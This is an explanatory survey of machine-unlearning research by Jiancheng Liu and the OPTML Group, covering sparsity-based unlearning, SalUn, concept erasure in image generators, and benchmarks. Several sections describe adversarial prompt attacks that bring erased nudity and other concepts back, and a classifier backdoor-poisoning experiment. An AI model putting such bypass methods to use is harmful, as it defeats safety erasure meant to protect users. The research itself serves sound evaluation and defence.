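# Jiancheng Liu's research on machine unlearning for safer generative models

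## Jiancheng Liu, the basics of unlearning, and the 2023 work on sparse image classifiers

Jiancheng Liu is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen data, concepts or knowledge no longer influence it. Jiancheng Liu's 2024 CV lists a bachelor's degree from the Yao Class, a selective computer-science programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, followed by two years as a research engineer at Taichi Graphics. It then lists a master's at Michigan State University under Sijia Liu, begun in spring 2023, and a 2024 internship at IBM Research. Sijia Liu's students work in the OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) Group. Jiancheng Liu's undated GitHub profile mentions a plan to start a doctorate in 2025, but the most recent affiliation on the public profiles is Michigan State. The page for Jiancheng Liu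 on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, includes papers on drone swarms and train grounding that are evidently by namesakes, so the 14 papers listed on Jiancheng Liu's profile on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, are a safer guide.

Jiancheng Liu is an equal first author of four unlearning papers: *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) with Jinghan Jia, *SalUn* (2023) with Chongyu Fan, *Challenging Forgets* (2024) with Fan, and *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) with Fan and Licong Lin. The CV lists Jiancheng Liu first on these papers, but the printed versions begin with Jia or Fan. On the group's other unlearning papers, Jiancheng Liu is one of several co-authors. Sijia Liu's CV of April 2026 lists the sparsity paper and *SalUn* among five representative publications in trustworthy machine learning.

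### What unlearning is, and why retraining sets the standard

Research on unlearning began with privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", but a company that deletes someone's records from its database may still hold a model trained on those records. Researchers later applied the same idea to other unwanted material, such as copyrighted text and images of nudity.

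An unlearning task splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The model should still perform well on the retain set. For image classifiers, researchers usually study removing either a whole class, such as every picture of an airplane, or a random sample from all the classes.

The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers call this Retrain, or exact unlearning. The new model never saw the forget set, so they judge every method that needs less compute by how close it comes to Retrain.

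Retraining is slow. Jia and colleagues needed about 43 minutes to retrain a small classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, the same network took about 26 hours, and each new deletion request would mean starting again. The group's later papers deal with much larger models. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Fan and colleagues note in *Simplicity Prevails* that retraining a language model is often impractical because of the cost and time involved.

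Approximate unlearning therefore starts from the existing model and updates it with little computation, aiming to produce a model close to the one Retrain would give. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model on the retain set for a few more passes so that the influence of the forget set fades. Gradient ascent uses the forget set instead. Ordinary training moves the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in the direction that lowers the error on each example, and gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction. It is very fast, taking about twenty seconds in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

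Influence-based unlearning tries to calculate the answer. It asks how the trained weights θ_o would have shifted if the forget examples had counted for nothing, and estimates the shift as

Δ(w) ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(1/N − w, θ_o).

Here N is the number of training examples, and w gives each one its new weight in the loss L, which is zero for the forget set and an equal share for the rest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Inverting H exactly is infeasible for a real network, so Jia and colleagues approximate the inverse. They also tested Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights, scaled according to how much performance on the retain set depends on them. Fisher forgetting takes about nine-tenths as long as Retrain, so it provides little of the time saving that approximate unlearning is meant to offer.

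### Five measures and one target

Earlier papers each checked some aspects of unlearning and skipped others. Jia and colleagues put five measures together, and the group kept them for its later work on classifiers:

- Unlearning accuracy is one minus the model's accuracy on the forget set.
- Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Jia and colleagues train the guesser on the model's confidence, using retain-set images and test images in equal numbers, and then run it on the forget set. The score is the share of forget-set images that it takes for images the model never trained on.
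- Remaining accuracy is accuracy on the retain set.
- Test accuracy is accuracy on new images. When a whole class goes, the test leaves that class out.
- Run time is how long the unlearning takes.

For the first two scores, the target is whatever Retrain gets, rather than the highest possible value. When Jia and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, Retrain had an unlearning accuracy of only 5.41%, because a good classifier correctly classifies most pictures it wasn't trained on, including the removed ones. A method that reached 50% in this test would have damaged the model, and anyone probing it might notice that it fails unusually often on the pictures someone wanted deleted. When a whole class is removed, Retrain reaches 100%, since the new model never learned to give that label.

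Jia and colleagues therefore average each method's distance from Retrain over the first four measures, leaving out run time. A smaller average is better.

### Why fewer weights should make forgetting easier

The paper proposes pruning the model before unlearning anything. Pruning permanently sets many of a network's weights to zero. The sparse model is written m ⊙ θ, where the mask m holds a 0 for each pruned weight and a 1 for each remaining one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Engineers mostly prune to save memory and computing time, and networks can tolerate a lot of pruning. ResNet-18, for example, can lose a large share of its weights with no loss of test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

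The argument for why this should help with unlearning extends an earlier analysis of gradient ascent by Anvith Thudi and colleagues. During training, a network takes in examples one after another, and each example pushes the weights a little. To remove one example, gradient ascent adds its gradient back, which cancels the direct push. But the push also moved the network to a slightly different place, and every later example then pushed from there. Those knock-on effects stay in the weights. The unlearning error e is the distance they leave between the gradient-ascent model and the one Retrain would have produced, and Jia and colleagues bound it for a pruned network:

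e(m) = O(η² t ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ σ(m)).

The O(…) means "at most roughly a constant times". The learning rate η is the size of each training step. It is squared because a knock-on effect takes two steps, one that displaces the weights and a later one that responds to the displacement. The number of training steps is t, and more steps let more of these effects accumulate. The factor ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ is how far the surviving weights have moved from their starting values θ_0. The last factor, σ(m), is the largest singular value of the Hessian among the surviving weights. It measures how sharply the loss curves, and the sharper the curve, the more a small displacement changes later gradients.

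Pruning affects the last two factors. Each zero in m removes one weight's movement from the distance, and the sharpest curvature among the remaining weights cannot exceed the sharpest among all of them. With everything else fixed, pruning can only lower the bound.

Sparsity also changes how a network trains, though, so the remaining weights may move further than they would have in the full network. The proof assumes a mask chosen before training, while the paper's main pruning method derives its mask from a trained model. Lowering the upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error. The bound is a decent reason to expect sparsity to help, but the claim has to rest on the experiments.

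### Prune first, then unlearn

The procedure first makes the network sparse, then applies any ordinary approximate unlearning method. Jia and colleagues wanted a pruning method that depends as little as possible on the forget set, does not lower test accuracy and runs quickly. By default they use one-shot magnitude pruning, which zeroes the trained network's smallest weights in a single pass. They also tried SynFlow, which prunes before training without using any data. In principle, this best avoids dependence on the forget set, but its results were generally further from Retrain.

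Iterative magnitude pruning, the usual way to find the most accurate sparse networks, fails here. It repeatedly trains the network on the whole training set and prunes a few weights. The forget set therefore affects which weights survive, so the mask carries some of its influence before unlearning begins. In the experiments, this method had the best test accuracy of the three, but its unlearning scores got worse as sparsity rose.

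The main results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These figures are for removing one class, averaged over ten trials. "Dense" is the full network, and "sparse" is the network with 95% of its weights set to zero.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy, dense (%) | Unlearning accuracy, sparse (%) | Average gap, dense | Average gap, sparse | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 | 0 | 43.23 |
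| Fine-tuning | 22.53 | 73.64 | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.08 | 98.09 | 7.12 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.93 | 94.83 | 5.32 | 1.98 | 38.91 |
| Influence-based | 87.82 | 99.47 | 5.41 | 1.10 | 3.25 |

Fine-tuning performs worst on the dense network and gains the most from pruning. After ten more passes over the retain set, the dense model still recognises more than three-quarters of the images from the class it should have lost. Pruning raises unlearning accuracy from 22.53% to 73.64% and cuts the average gap from 25.78 to 11.50, but the model still correctly classifies about a quarter of the forget set, while Retrain classifies none of it correctly. Influence-based unlearning does far better on the sparse network, and even on the dense one it comes closer to Retrain than fine-tuning does after pruning.

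Gradient ascent is the only method the bound applies to, and its average gap shrinks the least. It forgets more on the sparse network, but its accuracy on the retain set drops from 92.60% to 87.74%, which cancels most of the gain.

The sparse columns measure distance from Retrain on a sparse network, which has a test accuracy of 91.80%, compared with 94.83% for the dense version. Fine-tuning on the sparse network kept 94.32%, so its remaining 2.52-point gap in test accuracy arises because it is more accurate than the sparse Retrain model.

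Pruning helps unlearning fairly consistently, but the size of the effect varies too much with the network and the data to predict a particular gain. For fine-tuning on class removal, the 51-point jump on ResNet-18 is the largest gain in the paper. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, unlearning accuracy rose from 11.48% to 51.93%. On ImageNet, where the group stopped at 83% sparsity to protect test accuracy, it rose from 63.60% to 74.66%. Two other networks on CIFAR-10 gained only seven or eight points, with VGG-16 rising from 28.00% to 34.94% and ResNet-50 from 49.76% to 57.84%. Random removal on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was harder. The sparse Retrain model got 27.64% of the removed images wrong, while the fine-tuned sparse model got only 8.37% wrong.

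### A penalty in place of pruning

Pruning first means picking a sparsity level in advance. The paper's second method, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, avoids this by folding the push towards sparsity into fine-tuning:

θ_u = argmin over θ of L_u(θ; θ_o, D_r) + γ‖θ‖₁.

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the retain set D_r, starting from the original weights θ_o. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, scaled by γ. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero. Shrinking a weight that matters for the retain set would raise the first term, which limits how far it shrinks. Little counteracts the penalty on a weight that served mainly the forget set.

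The results were sensitive to γ, so Jia and colleagues compared three schedules on the random 10% removal. With a constant penalty, test accuracy fell to 87.30%, against 94.42% for Retrain. A penalty that grew over time kept more accuracy but forgot too little, with an unlearning accuracy of 3.80% against Retrain's 5.41%. The best schedule started high and decreased linearly, which encouraged sparsity early and allowed accuracy to recover in later passes. Its unlearning accuracy was 5.35%, very close to Retrain's, and its membership inference score was within half a point of Retrain's. Its test accuracy was about 3 points lower, but it took 2.53 minutes against 42.15 for Retrain.

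The method did even better on class removal. Unlearning accuracy reached 100%, compared with 22.53% for plain fine-tuning, and test accuracy was 1.43 points below Retrain. On the Swin Transformer, a quite different architecture, the penalty raised unlearning accuracy to 98.80%, from 8.56% with fine-tuning. On ImageNet, it reached 99.85% in under three hours. The method remained weakest at random removal on CIFAR-100, where membership inference classified 36.80% of the removed images as unseen, compared with 49.80% after Retrain, so much of their influence was still detectable.

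### Removing a backdoor

One experiment concerns safety rather than privacy. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a wrong label. The resulting model behaves normally on images without the patch but gives the attacker's label to images with it. Jia and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data this way and treated the poisoned images as the forget set.

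Before unlearning, the attack worked every time, however sparse the network was. Fine-tuning on the clean images reduced its success rate with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and the reduction was larger once sparsity reached 90%. The ℓ1 version also removed the backdoor effectively, without any pruning. The test assumes that the defender knows which images are poisoned, and finding them is often harder than removing the backdoor.

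### Limits of the evidence

The theoretical bound covers only gradient ascent on a single data point, while the experiments remove whole classes or thousands of images, mostly by other methods. Jia and colleagues list the lack of a provable guarantee for the ℓ1 version as a limitation.

The evidence for closeness to Retrain comes from small image classifiers, where it is practical to run Retrain and measure the gap. The group chose γ by searching the interval from 0.00001 to 0.1 for a good trade-off between test accuracy and unlearning accuracy. Someone with a model too expensive to retrain would have to choose γ without knowing the right unlearning accuracy.

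Jia and colleagues did not test language models, and pruning later failed to transfer to them. Problems with image generators appeared sooner. Later in 2023, Fan and colleagues tried the ℓ1 method on a small diffusion model for *SalUn*, and the model kept generating the airplanes it was meant to forget.

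## October 2023: erasing concepts from image generators, and how often they came back

In October 2023, Fan and colleagues released SalUn (saliency unlearning), which they built to fix two problems, one of them the leftover airplanes. They reported almost complete erasure from image generators. In another OPTML Group paper that month, researchers found that small changes to a prompt could bring erased material back in several well-known erased models. Jiancheng Liu is the sixth of that paper's eight authors.

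### Two faults in earlier methods

Methods that came close to Retrain when removing a little data were often further from it when removing more. When Fan and colleagues increased the share of CIFAR-10 training images removed at random from 10% to 50%, the average gap to Retrain rose from 2.26 to 5.72 for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, and from 2.67 to 8.13 for boundary shrink, a method that shifts a classifier's boundaries between classes. Influence-based unlearning was also unstable, since its unlearning accuracy varied widely with the setting of one parameter even when the share removed stayed at 10%.

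The other fault was that the methods failed on image generators. The group had trained the small diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with class names as prompts, and it still generated airplanes after either fine-tuning or the ℓ1 method. Gradient ascent removed too much and degraded the images of other classes, as did random labelling, which trains a model on the forget set with wrong labels. A better result was possible, because the retrained model generated unrelated images for the label "airplane" and still generated the other classes well.

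### How SalUn chooses and changes weights

SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. It first computes the forgetting loss ℓ_f, which is the model's ordinary training error on the forget set, and takes the gradient at the original weights θ_o. The gradient has one entry for each weight. A large entry means that a small change to that weight would strongly affect the error. SalUn turns these entries into a mask:

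m_S = 1 where |∇ℓ_f(θ_o)| is at or above the median, and 0 elsewhere.

The half of the weights with a 0 stay frozen, so the unlearned model is

θ_u = θ_o + m_S ⊙ Δθ,

where Δθ is the change made by further training. Unlike pruning, SalUn leaves the masked weights at their original values, which avoids having to find a sparse version of a diffusion model that still works well.

The next step trains the unfrozen weights. For a classifier, SalUn gives each forget-set image a random wrong label and trains on those images together with the correctly labelled retain set. For an image generator, it matches the forgotten concept with a different one and minimises

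E‖ε(x_t | c′) − ε(x_t | c)‖² + β · (training error on the retain set).

In this formula, x_t is an image of the forgotten concept with noise added, and ε is the model's estimate of that noise under a given prompt. The prompt to be forgotten is c, such as "airplane", c′ is a mismatched prompt, such as "car", and E is an average over images and noise. The first term trains the model to respond to "airplane" as it would to "car". The second preserves the model's ability to generate everything else, and β sets the balance between the two.

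Without the mask, random labelling had an average gap of 7.15 when removing 10% of CIFAR-10. Membership inference classified 37.36% of the removed images as unseen, against 12.88% after Retrain, so the removed images stood out. With the mask, that share fell to 14.39% and the average gap to 1.15. Adding the mask to fine-tuning cut its gap from 3.78 to 2.37, but adding it to gradient ascent made little difference. The choice of weights matters as well as their number, since a random mask on the small diffusion model led to noisy images and damaged other classes.

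The median is a workable default cut-off, though not always the best one. Freezing only 10% of the diffusion model's weights removed the airplanes but lowered image quality, while freezing 90% did not remove them. On classifiers, the best share of weights to freeze rose with the size of the forget set.

### The CIFAR-10 results and the "0.2% gap"

The table shows averages over ten trials on ResNet-18, in percent except for the last column.

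| Method and share removed | Unlearning accuracy | Remaining accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain, 10% | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| SalUn, 10% | 2.85 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
| ℓ1-sparse, 10% | 4.19 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.26 |
| Retrain, 50% | 7.91 | 100.00 | 91.72 | 19.29 | 0 |
| SalUn, 50% | 7.75 | 94.28 | 89.29 | 16.99 | 2.65 |
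| ℓ1-sparse, 50% | 1.44 | 99.52 | 93.13 | 4.76 | 5.72 |

SalUn had the smallest average gap in both tests and took under three minutes. In the abstract, Fan and colleagues cite "a 0.2% gap" to exact unlearning on CIFAR-10. That figure matches only the unlearning accuracy in the 50% test, where SalUn was 0.16 points from Retrain, while its accuracy on the remaining data was 5.72 points below Retrain's. The unlearning accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point across trials, so a match to within 0.16 is partly luck. Fan and colleagues warn against judging a method by one measure, and the average gap of 2.65 is a fairer summary.

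SalUn's lead over the ℓ1 method depends on the task. The two tied at removing a whole class from CIFAR-10, each with an average gap of 0.56. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SalUn's gap was 6.10 and the ℓ1 method's was 15.46.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers tuned the rival methods. Jia and colleagues had already tested plain fine-tuning on the same task, making ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. They got an unlearning accuracy of 6.83%, while Fan and colleagues got 0.63%. Retrain scored nearly the same in both papers. Both papers' appendices list ten passes over the data. Jia and colleagues searched for a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, and Fan and colleagues between 0.001 and 0.1, so the different ranges don't explain the weaker result.

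The SalUn appendix gives another value for fine-tuning, 11.38%, on the same task, which is the first round of an experiment that removes 10% of the data at a time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the runs used different learning rates. The runs that forgot more also had lower test accuracy, which was 94.06% in the run with the lowest unlearning accuracy, 90.13% in the middle run and 86.97% in the run with the highest.

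With that much variation in a baseline, a lead of about a point is weak evidence of which method is better. The ℓ1 method's average gap is 1.56 in Jia and colleagues' results and 2.26 in Fan and colleagues' rerun. SalUn's 1.15 is lower than both, but its lead shrinks from 1.11 points to 0.41 when measured against Jia and colleagues' figure.

### Erasing objects and nudity from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is an image generator with publicly released weights. Researchers had already proposed ways to erase concepts from it, and Fan and colleagues used two of these methods as baselines.

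Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs only a short description of the concept. A frozen copy of the model estimates the noise in a partly finished image twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the estimates is the push that the prompt gives the image. ESD then trains the model so that its estimate for the concept c becomes

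ε(x_t) − η[ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t)],

where ε(x_t) is the estimate with no prompt and η sets the strength. The minus sign reverses the push, so naming the concept now steers the image away from it. To erase an artist's style, ESD changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the image. To erase nudity, it changes the other layers, because nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The other baseline, *Forget-Me-Not*, is much faster and can finish in about 30 seconds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the model's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to parts of the image, and shrank the maps for the unwanted concept. They define forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content. That is a weaker aim than removing the visual content, since the model may still draw the concept if prompted with different wording.

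Fan and colleagues compared the three methods on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as churches and golf balls. They erased one class at a time, prompted the model for an image of it and used a classifier to check the result. SalUn and ESD performed almost equally, with average unlearning accuracies of 99.82% and 99.40%. Forget-Me-Not averaged 42.54%, ranging from 15.40% on golf balls to 93.80% on cassette players.

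SalUn did somewhat better on FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far generated images are from real ones; lower is better. Its average for the classes that should remain was 1.22, against 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much compute, so there is no Retrain score for comparison. On the small CIFAR-10 model, where retraining was feasible, SalUn's FID was 11.21, close to Retrain's 11.69, while ESD's was 17.37.

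The nudity test was closer to a real safety problem. To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images of nude people and 800 of clothed people with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model to respond to the nude prompt as it would to the clothed one. They tested it with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that can lead to inappropriate images, though many of the prompts never mention nudity. An automatic detector, NudeNet, counted the exposed body parts in the generated images. SalUn produced the fewest in every category, and ESD was second best.

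SalUn's unlearning accuracy scores near 100% come from tests on objects like golf balls. According to the abstract, SalUn achieves nearly 100% unlearning accuracy in preventing harmful images, but the nudity test results were image counts, not percentages.

The I2P prompts were also not adversarial, meaning nobody had altered them to get around the erasure. The test therefore measures how often an erased model produces nudity from unmodified prompts. Someone trying to bypass the erasure could get the model to produce it more often.

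### Five erased models under attack

Gandikota and colleagues had claimed that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", because it changes the weights themselves. They concluded that the weights of an erased model were safe to distribute.

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found otherwise. They attacked five erased models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts, Unified Concept Editing and Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights unchanged and steers each image away from unwanted content during generation. They did not test SalUn. The attacks used the erased model's weights (white-box access) and changed each prompt by only three to five tokens (words or pieces of words).

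The researchers chose prompts that produced the unwanted content in the original model. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that still produced it after erasure, for the two models they tested on every kind of material. The attack columns include prompts that worked without any change.

| Erased material | ESD, no attack | ESD, attack | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, attack |
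|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142 prompts) | 20.42 | 76.05 | 88.03 | 97.89 |
| Van Gogh's style (50 prompts) | 2 | 32 | 10 | 56 |
| Churches (50 prompts) | 14 | 60 | 52 | 96 |
| Parachutes (50 prompts) | 4 | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Tench, a fish (50 prompts) | 2 | 36 | 42 | 100 |
| Garbage trucks (50 prompts) | 2 | 24 | 40 | 98 |

ESD resisted the attack best overall, but the attack still raised its failures on nudity from 29 prompts to 108. Its failure rate rose from 27.12% to 80.82% on violence and from 30.99% to 85.01% on illegal activity.

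The failure rates without an attack are just as important, because they show how much the methods never erased. Forget-Me-Not still produced nudity for 125 of the 142 unaltered prompts, so the attack could add few failures. Safe Latent Diffusion failed on 33.10% of the nudity prompts without an attack and 82.39% with one. Unified Concept Editing still produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of the unaltered prompts.

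The 32% figure for ESD on Van Gogh is probably too low, because it counts only images for which a style classifier ranked Van Gogh first. Zhang, Jia and colleagues noticed that the classifier often ranked him too low for images that looked like his work, so they also counted images for which he ranked in the top three. By that count, ESD failed on 16% of the prompts without an attack and 76% with one.

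The wording of a prompt seems to affect how often an erased concept comes back, even when nobody is attacking the model. In the Imagenette test by Fan and colleagues, which used a bare request for the class, ESD had an unlearning accuracy of 98.60% on churches. With the more varied prompts that GPT-4 wrote for Zhang, Jia and colleagues, churches came back 14% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran ESD separately. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that ESD still generated churches after erasure, and that it had the lowest erasing performance of the methods compared.

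Changing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the ability to generate these images must have survived the erasure. It's less clear how a model retrained without the concept would have fared. Nobody can easily list every training image that contains nudity, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that a concept may come from a large and unknown part of the data.

The nearest thing to Retrain is Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers used 150,000 GPU-hours to train it on data filtered to exclude explicit images. Filtering evidently helped, but it didn't remove the concept either. On the full I2P set, Gandikota and colleagues got 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran adversarial prompts made for ESD on version 2.0, 42.48% produced nudity. They give no rate for the unaltered prompts on that version,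 so it is unknown how much of that figure is due to the attack.

### Does white-box access overstate the risk?

Most people use an image generator through a website or app, where they can't see its weights and the company running it can filter prompts and images. For them, the white-box figures probably overstate the everyday risk, and the no-attack rates are a better guide to what they might come across by accident.

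Keeping the weights private is only a partial defence. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also tried random changes to the text, which don't use the weights, with a limit of 40 tries. These had a success rate of 57.75% on nudity with ESD, compared with 76.05% for the full attack.

The objection mostly fails for openly released models, because anyone who downloads the weights has the access that the test assumes. ESD was meant for such models. Stable Diffusion originally came with a safety filter, and Gandikota and colleagues argued for changing the weights partly because users could so easily disable the filter. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also public, so a person who wants unsafe images can use it instead of attacking an erased copy. But a developer who releases only an erased version is relying on the erasure to withstand attacks, so the white-box test is the right one for that developer.

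The exact percentages apply to an old model. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images differently, although *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still includes ESD as a baseline in work on newer generators. The October 2023 papers left open whether SalUn would resist adversarial prompts, which the group tested in 2024. SalUn had matched ESD on plain prompts, but ESD then failed under attack, so SalUn's high scores were no evidence that it would hold up.

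## 2024: harder tests for erased image models, and training against attack

Between February and May 2024, the OPTML Group released a benchmark for erased image generators, a way to find the training data that is hardest to unlearn, and an erasure method that trains a model against adversarial prompts. Jiancheng Liu is a co-first author of the paper on hard-to-unlearn data and the sixth author of the other two.

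### UnlearnCanvas: two labels on every image

Earlier papers on concept erasure mostly tested a few targets. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared ten of these papers and found that none had measured what else a model lost when it forgot an artistic style. Style is also hard to score automatically. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, recognised the style of 85.4% of new WikiArt images but at most 56.7% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated after training on the same collection. The group had run into this problem in 2023, when its style classifier often ranked Van Gogh too low.

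UnlearnCanvas avoids it by using styles that are easy to tell apart. The researchers collected 400 photographs, 20 in each of 20 object classes such as dogs, towers and sandwiches, and used the online photo editor Fotor to redraw each one in 60 styles. This produced 24,000 styled images in addition to the 400 originals. The paper's main text seems to give "15M" as the number of images, but an appendix table shows that this is the resolution, about 15 million pixels per image.

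Every image has both a style label and an object label, so a single test can measure the effect of removing a style on objects, and the reverse. The test has four phases. To remove the Van Gogh style, for example, the researchers:

1. train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas until it can draw every object in every style, and train one classifier to recognise the styles and another to recognise the objects;
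2. apply an unlearning method to the generator, with Van Gogh as the target;
3. generate images from prompts for Van Gogh, for the other styles and for the objects;
4. run the classifiers on the results.

Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. In-domain retention is accuracy on the other styles, which shows whether the model can still imitate Picasso, for example. Cross-domain retention is accuracy on objects, such as horses. When the target is an object, in-domain retention covers the other objects and cross-domain retention covers styles. The researchers also record FID, running time, memory and storage.

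The style classifier recognised 98.8% of the images from the newly trained generator, so it is far more reliable than a WikiArt classifier. The drawback is that the styles are photo-editor effects, with names like "Magic Cube" and "Glowing Sunset". Removing the editor's version of Van Gogh is probably easier to define and check than removing everything a model has learned from his paintings.

### No method leads on every measure

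The researchers tested nine methods on 50 of the styles and all 20 objects. Five were familiar from 2023: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Unified Concept Editing, Ablating Concepts and SalUn. The newer ones were EraseDiff, ScissorHands, SPM and SEOT. The table gives percentages, where higher is better, except for FID, where lower is better.

| Method | FID | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
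|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 65.55 | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 131.37 | 88.48 | 56.77 | 46.60 | 45.64 | 90.63 | 73.46 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 182.01 | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 |
| Ablating Concepts | 54.21 | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 |
| SalUn | 61.05 | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 |
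| SEOT | 62.38 | 56.90 | 94.68 | 84.31 | 23.25 | 95.57 | 82.71 |
| SPM | 59.79 | 60.94 | 92.39 | 84.33 | 71.25 | 90.79 | 81.65 |
| EraseDiff | 81.42 | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 |
| ScissorHands | 119.34 | 95.84 | 80.42 | 43.27 | 80.73 | 81.15 | 67.99 |

ESD erases styles best and Unified Concept Editing erases objects best, but Unified Concept Editing also does the most damage. After it removes one object, the model draws the other objects correctly only 39.35% of the time. SalUn has the best balance. It is the only method to score at least 90% on all four retention measures, but about one image in seven still shows the target. SalUn scored almost perfectly on Imagenette in 2023, so that easier test did not detect some of what SalUn fails to erase.

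Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that cross-domain retention is harder than in-domain retention. This holds for eight of the nine methods when they erase an object, but for only six when they erase a style. SalUn is an exception in both cases.

Unlearning accuracy also has a weakness, because any image the classifier fails to recognise counts as forgotten, even a ruined one. After ESD removes an object, prompts for it tend to produce vague pictures resembling waves and foliage, which the classifier labels "Sea" or "Trees", so ESD scores worst when the object to remove is the sea. SalUn's replacements are more varied and usually keep a recognisable outline and the requested style, which is consistent with SalUn being trained to substitute one concept for another.

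The methods differ more when the target is a single combination of object and style. The researchers tried to remove 50 such combinations, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh images. ESD scored 91.42% for erasure but removed far more than the combination, keeping only 4.88% of images in the same style and 14.72% of images of the same object. SalUn kept 62.45% and 70.93%, respectively, but scored 42.21% for erasure. That score is low partly because an image counts as a success only if it shows neither the object nor the style. A dog in a different style therefore counts as a failure, even though it would be a sensible output from a model that had lost only the combination.

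### Erased styles that return

When the researchers applied the group's 2023 attack, adding five tokens to each prompt, the unlearning accuracy of all nine methods fell below 60%. Unified Concept Editing dropped from over 90% on ordinary prompts to under 50%.

Removing more styles could bring back ones erased earlier, even without an attacker. The researchers removed six styles one after another and rechecked the earlier ones each time. With ESD, unlearning accuracy on the first style fell from 100% to 87% after four removals and 75% after six. With SalUn, it fell from 84% to 64%. Removing a Byzantine style gives a model no new information about cartoons, so a style that comes back this way must have survived in the weights. This is some of the clearest evidence in the group's work that erasure can hide a concept without removing it.

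Repeated removals also did increasing damage to what the models were supposed to keep. ESD's average retention fell from 77.46% after one removal to 12.95% after six, and Unified Concept Editing's fell from 81.42% after one to 29.38% after two. SalUn's was still 60.19% after six. With most of these methods, a company that receives deletion requests every week would soon have an unusable model.

### Why random forget sets are a weak test

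Unlearning tests for image classifiers usually removed a random sample of the training data, and scores varied from one sample to the next. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues (2024) looked instead for the sample that is hardest to unlearn. Their method gives each training image a weight, unlearns the images with high weights, then shifts weight towards images that the unlearned model still classifies correctly. It repeats these steps about 20 times.

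On CIFAR-10, the method found forget sets containing 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the data. Even Retrain, the model trained from scratch without these images, classified essentially all of them correctly, giving an unlearning accuracy of 0.00%. With random forget sets of the same sizes, it misclassified between 5% and 6% of the images. The hard-to-forget images are typical ones, with many near-equivalents in the retain set. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, many of the images chosen for a hair-colour task showed blonde women, a common and easily learned group.

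A random forget set mixes such images with unusual ones, so its average score is a poor measure of either. On the hard sets, unlearning accuracy cannot distinguish Retrain from a model that has forgotten nothing, because both would classify the images correctly. One method in the comparison retrains only the last layer and barely forgets anything, with an unlearning accuracy of 0.02% on random sets. Its average gap to Retrain was 4.36 on those sets but 0.08 on the hardest ones.

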